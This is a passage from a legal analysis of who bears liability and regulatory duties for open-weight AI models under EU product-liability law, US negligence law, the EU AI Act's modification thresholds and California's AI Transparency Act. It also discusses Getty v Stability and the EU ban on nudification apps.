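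The definition of a substantial modification creates a similar problem. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change counts only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also affects the hazard. A developer that tests hostile fine-tuning has arguably foreseen it, so its diligence might prevent a company that later makes the same change from counting as the new manufacturer. A private person who alters a model to hurt someone does not become a manufacturer either, because the rule applies only to commercial supply or use, though other national laws would still apply.

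A developer is liable for defects that existed at release, even if it no longer controls the model. Suppose someone removes a model's safety training for $200 and uses the model to injure a person. The victim might argue that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were so easy to remove. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The developer would reply that people choose open weights because they can retrain them, whereas a vulnerability is a failure of the product. This reply is a persuasive defence of openness itself, but it is less persuasive if the model had a dangerous capability that the developer could have left out.

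### A free download and a paid service

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that is not developed or supplied as part of a commercial activity. A university group that posts weights for research would normally be exempt. If a company then built those weights into a product, the company, not the university, would be liable for defects in the weights.

A company that publishes weights for free and sells a hosted version faces two obstacles. First, its model has to be free and open-source software, which the recitals describe as software whose source code is openly shared and which people can freely use, modify and redistribute. Restrictions on use, like those in Meta's Llama licences, would probably disqualify a model, and it is unclear whether a developer can withhold its training code and still qualify. Second, the release has to be non-commercial. Charging nothing is not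 enough to show this, because the Directive covers products that a business supplies free of charge, for example in a sponsoring campaign. The company could argue that the download and the service are separate, but the free weights advertise the paid version.

The European Commission explains that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also covers open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the Commission's guidance treats paid enterprise editions and services monetised through software as commercial activity. The guidance concerns a different law, but it suggests that a company selling a hosted version would struggle to claim the exemption for its free weights.

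If the exemption fails, the company's position would probably be as follows:

| Source of the defect | Hosted version | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| The model as first released | The company is liable | The company is liable |
| A faulty update from the company | The company is liable | The company is liable for copies with the update |
| A missing safety update | The company is liable, since it can install the update itself | The company may be liable if it published no fix, but probably not if the holder ignored one |
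| Someone else's fine-tuning | The company is liable if it authorised the change | A commercial modifier is liable if the change is substantial; the company may be too if its licence counts as authorisation |

The company cannot use its licence or terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, so people harmed by copies a developer never knew about could bring claims against it nearly a decade after it published the weights.

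### Negligence when a stranger misuses a model

In the United States, someone harmed by a stranger's misuse of a published model could sue the developer for negligence under state law. The victim would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm in a way the law recognises. Courts seldom allow such claims for purely financial losses, so the clearest cases involve injury or damage to property.

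The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, states that people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owe a duty of reasonable care. Courts sometimes make exceptions when a stranger's crime causes the harm. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed shooting victims no duty over how they marketed and distributed their guns. The court was concerned about the number of potential claimants and the remote connection between a maker and a shooter. It also asked whether the defendants were in the best position to protect against the risk. A developer would rely on the first two points, and a victim on the third, because only the developer can test the model or withhold it before release.

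A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, the relevant probability is the reduction. Suppose a test costs $2 million and would lower the chance of a $1 billion harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The test would reduce the expected loss by $5 million, so the developer should run it. Withholding the weights is also a precaution, but its burden includes what every lawful user would lose.

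The victim must then prove that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. If a developer skipped a test that would have found nothing, skipping it did not cause the harm. A developer could also argue that the criminal would have used another open model, and comparisons like OpenAI's would support that defence. The defence is strongest for a developer that releases a model with ordinary capabilities, and is unavailable to the first developer to release a dangerous one.

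The developer's best argument against liability is that a stranger chose to commit the crime. Courts may treat a deliberate crime as a "superseding cause", which relieves an earlier careless party of liability. Under the Restatement, however, it does not do so if the risk of such a crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, someone whose job is to lock a building cannot avoid liability for leaving it open by blaming the burglar.

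Courts reached different results in two cases against manufacturers whose products terrorists had used. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the makers of fertiliser products used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The products were not explosive until the bombers combined them with other ingredients. In 2003, a federal judge in New York allowed claims over the September 11 attacks to proceed against Boeing, partly because a secure cockpit door should guard against the risk of a hijacker getting in.

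A model's safety training resembles the cockpit door, since its purpose is to prevent misuse, but hostile fine-tuning resembles the bombers' chemistry. The developer's liability would therefore depend largely on what it knew or should have known. If its own tests showed that cheap fine-tuning produced serious help with a biological weapon, and it published the weights anyway, it would find it hard to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. A developer whose general-purpose model was used in an unusual crime would have a much better defence.

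### Downloaded and hosted models in Getty v Stability

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in England. Getty mainly alleged that Stability had taken millions of its pictures without consent to train Stable Diffusion, but it dropped this claim because there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty also complained that the model sometimes produced pictures with imitations of its watermarks. The case concerned trade marks and copyright, but Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had to consider who was responsible for models that users downloaded and for models they used through Stability's own services.

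Stability provided the computing for the first versions and announced their release. CompVis, an academic research group in Munich, posted the files on its own GitHub and Hugging Face pages. The High Court of England and Wales held that Stability was not directly liable for that release, because funding the work did not make it the publisher and its links to the CompVis pages only directed people to the files. Getty had expressly said it was not claiming that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis.

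Stability accepted responsibility for releasing the later versions and for offering the early ones through its own services. It argued that users controlled the output because they wrote the prompts. The judge found that Stability had more control over the model on its hosted services than over downloaded copies, whose users could change the code and train the model further. But she refused to treat users as wholly responsible for the output in either case, because Stability had trained the later models and chosen their data, and was responsible for the weights. Since nobody wants a watermark on a picture, she found it hard to see how users controlled when one appeared, "by whatever access mechanism" they used the model.

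Getty's lawyers had accepted that users who prompt the model for child sexual abuse material commit the offence themselves, and the judge agreed. She distinguished this deliberate misuse from a watermark, which may appear even if the user did not ask for it.

Getty's trade mark victory was small. The court found that early versions of the model had infringed the iStock mark when users reached them through Stability's hosted services, according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. The law firm CMS says Getty also succeeded on some Getty Images watermarks generated by version 2.1, and describes the infringements as isolated and historic.

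The remaining copyright claim failed because the judge held that the model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures. She also made findings on how people obtained the model, in case she was wrong. Downloads to computers in the UK would count as importing the model, and Stability was responsible for distributing the versions it put on Hugging Face. Using a hosted service on foreign servers would not count, because the user never receives a copy. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on copyright but refused Stability permission on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

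### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI that makes sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban. It covers placing such an "AI system" on the market, putting it into service or using it, according to the wording Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

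The ban plainly covers a company that turns an image model into a nudification app, and it can also apply to general image generators. Under the provisional deal of May 2026, it would cover systems that companies market without reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) describes a similar requirement in the final rules, with safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

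It is less clear whether the ban applies to the developer of a model that others adapted. The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which needs further parts, such as a user interface. A developer that offers its model through an app provides a system, but one that publishes only weights can argue that it supplied a model and that whoever built the app supplied the system. Euronews (2026) interpreted the provisional deal more broadly, as making developers of large models directly responsible and requiring permanent safety blocks in their core software. The words Jarovsky quotes do not clearly support that reading. If the developer published a complete system, an open-source licence would not exempt it, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

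If a developer publishes a complete image generator with good safeguards and someone else removes them, then under the safeguard requirement the developer appears to have complied and the modifier appears to be responsible for the altered system. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (April 2026) called for this result, arguing that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable for other people's misuse or for jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards).

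It is unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a downloadable model. At the Getty trial, a Stability engineer testified that the model itself could produce explicit images, while the filters for prompts and outputs ran on the company's servers, which people who download the model do not use. A more durable safeguard would have to affect the weights themselves, for example by excluding sexual images from the training data, although further training might undo it. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). For now, a developer that publishes only weights can reasonably argue that the ban does not apply to it, but cannot be sure.

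### Deterrence and the misuser's responsibility

Critics object that liability would discourage developers from publishing useful models. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that Llama 3.1 performed about as well as leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for complex hospital cases, and could help doctors while protecting patients' data. They also describe WormGPT, which was built on the open model GPT-J and which criminals use to write malware and phishing emails. A developer that gives its weights away receives only a fraction of the benefit to users. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

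This objection is stronger against the Product Liability Directive than against negligence. A court applying negligence law can weigh the benefits of a release, and a developer that takes reasonable care is not liable. The Directive has no defence of reasonable care, so a developer that tested its model thoroughly would still be liable for a defect unless another defence applied, such as proof that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Its exemption for non-commercial software protects universities and volunteers, but not a company that publishes weights to attract customers.

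Nobel and colleagues, like Brooks, complain that SB 1047 demanded things open developers could not do. Limiting developers' duty to the care they take before release answers this complaint. Developers would still be uncertain how much care is enough, which may deter small developers more than large ones, because small developers may be unable to afford extensive testing or a long lawsuit. Legislators could specify which tests are sufficient and protect developers whose models pass them, but some victims would then go uncompensated when the tests missed a danger.

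The other objection is that the misuser is the true cause of the harm. The misuser usually deserves most of the blame, but a harm can have several causes. Under the Directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim even if a third party's act contributed to the damage. Some American states let juries divide damages between a careless company and a criminal. This reflects each party's fault more closely, but the victim may not be fully compensated if the criminal cannot pay.

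The objection becomes stronger as the misuser contributes more. Someone who spends $200 on removing a model's refusals mostly exposes abilities the developer put there. A group that spends millions of dollars training the model on new, dangerous data may create abilities the model never had. Releasing the weights contributed to both results, but the developer is much more responsible for the first than for the second.

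## The view that control passes to whoever changes the model enough

The third view is that the developer remains responsible for a model unless somebody changes it beyond a set threshold, in which case the modifier is responsible for the changed version. The EU AI Act works roughly this way for general-purpose models. The European Commission, which enforces those rules, has expressed the threshold as an amount of computing.

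### Duties by role

The Act assigns duties by role, and its rules for general-purpose models give duties only to the provider, according to the European Commission's FAQ. A provider develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

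How a model is supplied makes little difference. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples such as an API, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own machines and a file in a public repository. A company that uploads its model to a repository run by another company is the provider.

Every provider must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run and for as long as the model is available or in use. These duties therefore continue after the weights are published, whereas the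 shutdown duty in SB 1047 would have ended at that point.

Recital 97 of the Act recognises that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models". A new model needs a provider, and the obvious candidate is whoever made the change, so that person may take on a provider's duties. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not define how much change makes a model new. The Commission's guidelines fill that gap. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

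### The case for moving duties to the modifier

A company that trains a downloaded model on its own data knows what the data contained, whether it had permission to use the data and how the model behaved afterwards. The developer may not know that the company exists. A law that made the developer summarise the company's data would have the same flaw as the early drafts of SB 1047, which seemed to require developers to shut down copies they had no access to.

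The Commission similarly argues that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification would change a model's systemic risk, so the developer's assessment will not cover that change. It also relies on general EU product guidance, under which a product may count as new if it was overhauled to change its performance, purpose or type.

Modifiers know their own change much better than they know the model they changed, which weakens the argument from knowledge. A company that fine-tunes downloaded weights usually can't tell what the developer trained them on, and a fault may come from the combination of old and new training. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guide by compliance professionals, criticizes suppliers for often telling their customers too little to assess a model properly. The argument therefore supports making modifiers responsible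 for what they added, but not releasing the developer from responsibility for the rest.

### The one-third threshold

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

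Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the amount of training data. If a modifier trains all of a model's parameters, their number is the same for the modification as for the original training, so the threshold amounts to using more than a third as much data as the developer did. For a model trained on 13 trillion tokens, the leaked figure for GPT-4, that would be over 4 trillion tokens. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a fixed amount of extra data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a single FLOP figure would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

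The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet the threshold and described the threshold as "primarily forward-looking". Endal and colleagues object that changes that use little compute can also alter a model's risks. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models instead.

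It is unclear whether a change that uses little compute could ever make someone a provider. In theory it could, because the threshold is only indicative. But in a separate FAQ, the European Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that read only the FAQ would think the threshold was the whole rule.

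If someone cheaply removes the safety training from a model with systemic risk and sells the result in the EU, the Commission could argue that this significantly changed the risk. The seller could point out that the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from the systemic-risk rules, and argue that removing them cannot matter either. The Commission would have the better case, because a safeguard can reduce a risk without eliminating it. Someone who made the same change but kept the model private would not be a provider either way, because they would have placed nothing on the market.

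### What happens when the modifier doesn't know the original figure

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the developer used, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For original models that pose systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes such risk. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose.

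These substitutes can differ greatly from the real threshold. For a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, the real threshold is a third of that, or about 1.7×10^26 FLOP. A modifier who doesn't know the training figure and can't estimate it faces a threshold of about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which is fifty times lower. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, the price implied by SB 1047's original thresholds, a modifier subject to the real threshold could spend about $170 million on computing before becoming a provider, while one subject to the substitute could spend only about $3.3 million.

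| Original model | Training compute | Threshold if the modifier knows the compute | Threshold if it can't | Effect of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, presumed from compute | 5×10^26 | 1.7×10^26 | 3.3×10^24 | 50 times lower |
| No systemic risk | 8×10^24 | 2.7×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 | 80 times lower |
| Systemic risk, designated by the Commission | 2×10^24 | 6.7×10^23 | 3.3×10^24 | 5 times higher |

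The case in the last row can arise because the Commission can designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. In that unusual case, the modifier benefits from not knowing how much compute was used to train the original model.

A fine-tune of 10^25 FLOP on the largest model in the table would use 2 per cent of the original compute. The same fine-tune would make the company a provider or not, depending on whether it knew the original compute. The low substitute used when that figure is unknown gives modifiers a reason to find it out, but the developer holds the information. Developers must record their compute for the authorities, but the Commission's summary of what they must tell companies that build on their models does not include it.

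Modifiers of open-weight models should need the substitute less often, because they can count the parameters in the files and, if the developer has disclosed how much data it used, estimate the compute from the two numbers. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30 per cent margin of error. For an estimate of 5×10^26 FLOP, the true threshold could be anywhere between about 1.2×10^26 and 2.2×10^26, so a modifier near the threshold can't be certain whether it has crossed it.

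### Two modifiers who each use 30 per cent

Suppose two companies modify this model one after the other, and each uses 30 per cent of the original compute, or 1.5×10^26 FLOP. The first is below the threshold of 1.7×10^26 and does not become a provider. The second starts from the first company's version. The guidelines do not address successive modifiers, so it is unclear which model counts as the "original" for the second company:

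- If it is the developer's model, the threshold is still 1.7×10^26 FLOP and the second company is below it.
- If it is the version that the second company received, which took 6.5×10^26 FLOP in total, the threshold rises to about 2.2×10^26 and the company is further below it.

Neither company becomes a provider under the one-third test, even though the final model took 60 per cent more compute than the one the developer released. If the Commission treated each new version as the original model for the next modifier, every company in a chain could add just under a third of all the compute used before it. After three companies, the total could approach 2.4 times the original compute without anyone crossing the threshold.

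The Commission could reasonably add the two modifications together if one company made both, or if one company worked on the other's behalf. For unrelated companies this would be unfair, because the second would take on duties because of training that the first chose to do. It would be better to apply the general test and ask whether the second company's own work significantly changed the model it received. That would cover some modifiers below the one-third threshold, but it would lose the certainty that the threshold was meant to provide.

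This assumes the companies know the original figure. If they could neither learn nor estimate it, the substitute threshold would apply, and both would be providers because each used 45 times that amount.

A modification can also take a model past the systemic-risk line without passing the one-third threshold. The guidelines count the compute behind existing weights when someone builds on them, so if a developer trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 30 per cent, the total is 1.04×10^25 FLOP. But the modifier used less than a third of the original compute, so under that test the new version would have no provider and nobody would have to notify the Commission. The sensible reading is that crossing the line is itself a significant change in systemic risk, which would make the modifier a provider under the general test.

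### Who counts as the modifier

The one-third threshold applies only to outsiders. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the final version made this explicit. If a developer retrains its own model, or has someone do so on its behalf, the Commission treats every version from the same main training run as one model. A developer could therefore double the compute without creating a new model, even though an outsider who added slightly more than a third would create one. The difference is defensible, since the developer already has duties for the whole model. It also benefits developers, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until August 2027, and the Commission accepts in its FAQ that this grace period may still apply to a new release from an old training run.

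The position is less clear for outsiders. Endal and colleagues ask how a company that substantially modifies one of these older models should comply now, when the developer may have no duties until 2027.

When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, the customer chooses the data, but the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. On that basis, the developer would probably be the modifier, and the threshold for outsiders would not apply. If the customer did the same training on downloaded weights, the customer would be the modifier.

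### What the modifier takes on

When a modifier becomes a provider, Recital 109 limits its duties to the modification. It can add a description of its changes to the existing documentation, and its copyright policy and training summary need cover only the data it used. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The developer is still the provider of the model it released, so responsibility is divided between the developer and the modifier.

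This division is harder to maintain for models with systemic risk. If a modifier becomes the provider of a changed version of such a model, the Commission presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it. The guidelines do not repeat here that the modifier's duties are limited to the modification, and it is difficult to see how that limit could work. A company can list its own data separately, but it can't test whether a modification makes a model better at designing weapons without testing the whole model.

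The Commission justifies the one-third threshold by saying that a developer can't reasonably foresee the effect of modifications above it. This implies that a developer of a model with systemic risk should consider smaller modifications in its own assessment, at least when they are likely. It might do so by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Here the third view depends on the second, because somebody has to be responsible for the many changes that are too small to make the modifier a new provider.

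### Excluding the EU market

Duties can also pass to a company that has not changed the model. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The Commission treats the model as having reached the EU market with the product, and the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including in products meant for the EU, the company that built the product becomes the provider.

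This rule fits badly with the argument from knowledge. The company has not trained or modified the model, so it would have no duties if they covered only modifications, and would otherwise have to document training it never saw. In practice the rule mainly gives companies a reason to avoid models whose developers have excluded the EU. It also lets a developer shed duties through its terms of supply.

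A licence clause alone may not be enough for a public download, because the Commission's rule concerns models first made available outside the EU, and a file that anyone in the EU can download does not clearly fit that description. A developer relying on the exclusion would be safer if it also blocked downloads from the EU.

### The open-source exemption

The Act exempts providers of some open models from three duties. They need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which include the most capable open-weight models.

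To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and must license the model so that anyone can access, use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research, forbid redistribution or require a further licence once a product has a certain number of users. It accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A permissive licence with a short safety policy, like the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, would probably qualify. A company that inherited a provider's duties because the licence excluded the EU could not rely on the exemption, since such a licence probably would not qualify.

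The provider must also not monetise the model. Charging businesses while academics use it free would count, as would offering the model only on the provider's own paid website. Optional paid services do not count if the free version remains fully usable, so a company that publishes its weights and also sells a hosted version could keep the exemption. An exemption would be harder to claim under the Product Liability Directive, where the paid service suggests that the free release is commercial. The Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law, so the same release could be exempt under one law and not the other.

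Modifiers can presumably use the exemption too. A modifier that crossed the threshold and openly published a model without systemic risk would have to do little more than adopt a copyright policy and summarise the data it added.

### Whether the Commission revised the guidelines in 2026

The Commission's guidelines carry the reference C(2025) 5045 and the date 18 July 2025, as does the web page where the Commission published them, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* also dates them to July 2025. Another law firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (30 July 2026), gives the date as 18 July 2026 in its opening summary and 28 April 2026 further down. Both dates are probably mistakes, but if either were right, the one-third threshold might be out of date.

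The rules Mayer Brown summarises match those of 2025, with no additions. In April 2026 the Commission's FAQ still gave the one-third test and both substitute thresholds. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines as technology and the market evolve, but there is no good evidence that it had changed them by the summer of 2026.

### AI systems

The Act uses a different rule for AI systems, the finished products that people build from models. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that that system becomes high-risk. High-risk uses include recruitment and education. The rules for these uses apply from December 2027, and those for AI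 in regulated products from August 2028.

A modification is substantial, regardless of how much computing it uses, if the original provider did not foresee it in its conformity assessment (the check it must complete before sale) and it affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for screening applicants to entry-level jobs. If the retailer's staff reconfigure it to assess existing employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and add video analysis, they have probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether they have if they only retrain it on the latest year's applications. A provider can reduce the number of future changes that could count as substantial by describing more of them in its initial assessment.

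A change of purpose can shift duties without any change to the weights. In another of CERRE's examples, a company takes a general-purpose chat system and writes prompts that make it rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the rules for models don't count this as a modification. CERRE finds it harder to say what happens if the company buys the same system as an assistant for all its staff and someone in human resources uses it to compare CVs.

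When duties shift under Article 25, the original provider stops being the provider of that system. This is closer to a real transfer than the rule for models, where the developer keeps its duties for the original model. The original provider must still help its successor with documentation, known failures and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 would treat a system as high-risk from the start if the vendor presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, which gives vendors another reason to exclude them.

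A developer that publishes only weights has not supplied a system, so it has no such role to hand over. But Article 25 also requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help it will give. The Act exempts people who publish free and open-source tools, but expressly excludes general-purpose models from the exemption. Read literally, Article 25 would require a developer to have a written agreement with every company that built a high-risk system on its downloaded weights, including companies it did not know about.

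## The view that licensors, hosts and download sites share control

Under the fourth view, licensors, hosts and download sites can each prevent some harms that the others cannot, so each should answer for how it uses its power. California's AI Transparency Act puts much of this view into law, though its aim is narrower than SB 1047's. It is meant to help people tell whether a picture, video or recording came from an AI system. The legislature has repeatedly changed how the act divides that work among developers, licensees and download sites.

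### The case for dividing the duties

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, makes the general argument. It makes the developer responsible for testing and release. A download site decides what to display about a file's origin, which security checks to run and whom to let in. A company that builds a product on the model decides what data and tools it can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what to log.

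The essay compares this shared control to drink-driving law. American states set alcohol limits for drivers and license bars. In many states, a victim can also sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer who then caused a crash, though the bar's duty does not excuse the driver. The rules for bars and drivers apply at different moments, and either might prevent the crash.

Dividing duties this way is useful because it identifies people who can still act after the release. In the essay's view, these duties do not fully replace care before release. The essay would let a government block publication if the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

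Sharing control is difficult because the party with the power to act often lacks the necessary knowledge. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The company can delete any of them, but it can hardly know how each one behaves. A developer might recognise an altered copy of its own model but be unable to delete it. Divided duties therefore work only if information reaches whoever can use it, which California has had trouble arranging.

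### Revocation under the 2024 Act

The California Legislature created the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) through Senate Bill 942 (SB 942). The Act applied to "covered providers", meaning anyone who produced a generative AI system that was open to the public in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. It required them to embed a hidden, machine-readable disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems created. The disclosure had to identify the provider and the system, give the time and date, and carry a unique identifier. Providers also had to offer a free tool for checking whether content came from their systems. The disclosure rules do not cover text, so they do not affect a text-only model such as gpt-oss-120b.

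A provider that licensed its system had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system able to make these disclosures. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled that ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The Attorney General, a county counsel or a city attorney could ask a court to enforce that. A provider that broke the Act owed $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation.

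The rule used the licensor's legal power as a substitute for the technical power it had lost. This makes sense when two companies negotiate a licence, because they know each other's identity and can include a right to revoke, but it suits public downloads poorly. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, which describes its copyright grant as perpetual and irrevocable and which anyone can accept without giving a name.

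### A duty for download sites

Assembly Bill 853 (AB 853), which Governor Newsom approved in October 2025, postponed the Act's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for social media platforms, camera makers and download sites. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) calls a download site a "GenAI hosting platform" and defines it as a website or app that makes a generative system's source code or weights available for download, whether free or paid. From 1 January 2027, such a site must not "knowingly make available" a system that does not place the required disclosures.

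An earlier draft, from May 2025, was broader. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), it defined a hosting platform as any website that made a system available "for use", which would have included companies that run models for others. The draft also applied whether or not the platform knew that disclosures were missing, and it would have banned tools designed mainly to remove disclosures. The final text omits all three provisions, so a host that runs a model but does not offer its weights for download has no duty under this part of the Act.

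Much depends on the word "knowingly", which the Act does not define. The Act probably does not require a site to test every upload. A site that receives a specific, credible complaint and leaves the file up would struggle to claim it did not know. A model whose description advertises the absence of watermarks falls between those cases, since the description might give the site good reason to suspect it.

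*SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a commentary from August 2026, points out that the duty has no size threshold, so it also applies to a university's mirror or a small project's release page. The commentary predicts that cautious sites will filter uploads, block Californians or make uploaders attest that their models comply, because assessing each model would be too much work. A large site seems most likely to require attestation, which takes little effort and gives the site some evidence of what it believed, although an uploader who has deliberately removed the disclosures will readily attest falsely.

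The penalties for download sites may be small. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and the clause that makes each day a separate violation covers providers subject to the law, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, but not download sites. A provider in breach for 100 days would owe $500,000, while a site that knowingly offered one non-compliant model for that long might owe $5,000, unless a court treated each download as a separate violation.

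### The 2026 dispute over revocation

Senator Josh Becker's Senate Bill 1000 (SB 1000) began as a set of fixes to the Act before it took effect. By June 2026 the bill required providers to include in their licences a right to end a licensee's authorisation if the licensee modified the system so that it no longer complied. A provider that knew of such a change would have had 72 hours to end the authorisation.

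The June version also limited providers' duties by requiring them to act only against an "identifiable" licensee and stating that they did not have to monitor or investigate what licensees did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes the changes to the licensing rules as a way to make them compatible with common licensing practices. TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that developers would have to police other people's compliance, and asked for the bill to place duties directly on licensees instead.

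Later that month, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, an image-model company, in asking for further amendments. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, because developers need to know they can keep using the code they build on, and that a developer therefore could not use one of these licences and also obey a law that required revocation. The coalition also thought revocation was unnecessary, because the Act already applied directly to people who modified and deployed AI systems. It preferred the EU's code of practice on transparency, which, according to GitHub, only requires open-source developers to notify downstream users of best practices in the documentation.

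In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) disagreed on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. Kühn argued that the dispute was beside the point because none of the widely used generative systems is free software, and noted that GitHub had not named any system whose distribution the law would prevent. He also argued that the licences could accommodate the Act's requirements. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, let a distributor add its own terms, including one that satisfies the Act. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires people who distribute modified versions to keep them under the same licence, already ends automatically for anyone who breaks its terms.

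The first of these arguments is true of chatbots that people reach through a company's servers, but those were not the coalition's main concern. Black Forest Labs has published the weights of an image model, FLUX.1 [schnell], under Apache 2.0. Strict definitions of open source may exclude the model because the company withheld the training data, but its licence is still irrevocable.

Kühn's arguments about licences also have gaps, some of which people pointed out in replies to the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) on social media. Every open-source licence permits modification, so a licensee who removes a disclosure does not break the licence, and the licensor has no ground for ending it. A developer could add a condition against removing disclosures, but the licence would then restrict modification, and most of the open-source community would stop calling the software open. The developer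 also could not add the condition to copies it had already released.

The GPL argument arguably helps the coalition. Kühn relied on a clause that requires anyone who cannot satisfy both the licence and another legal obligation to stop distributing the work altogether. This resolves the conflict by ending the open release, which is what the coalition feared.

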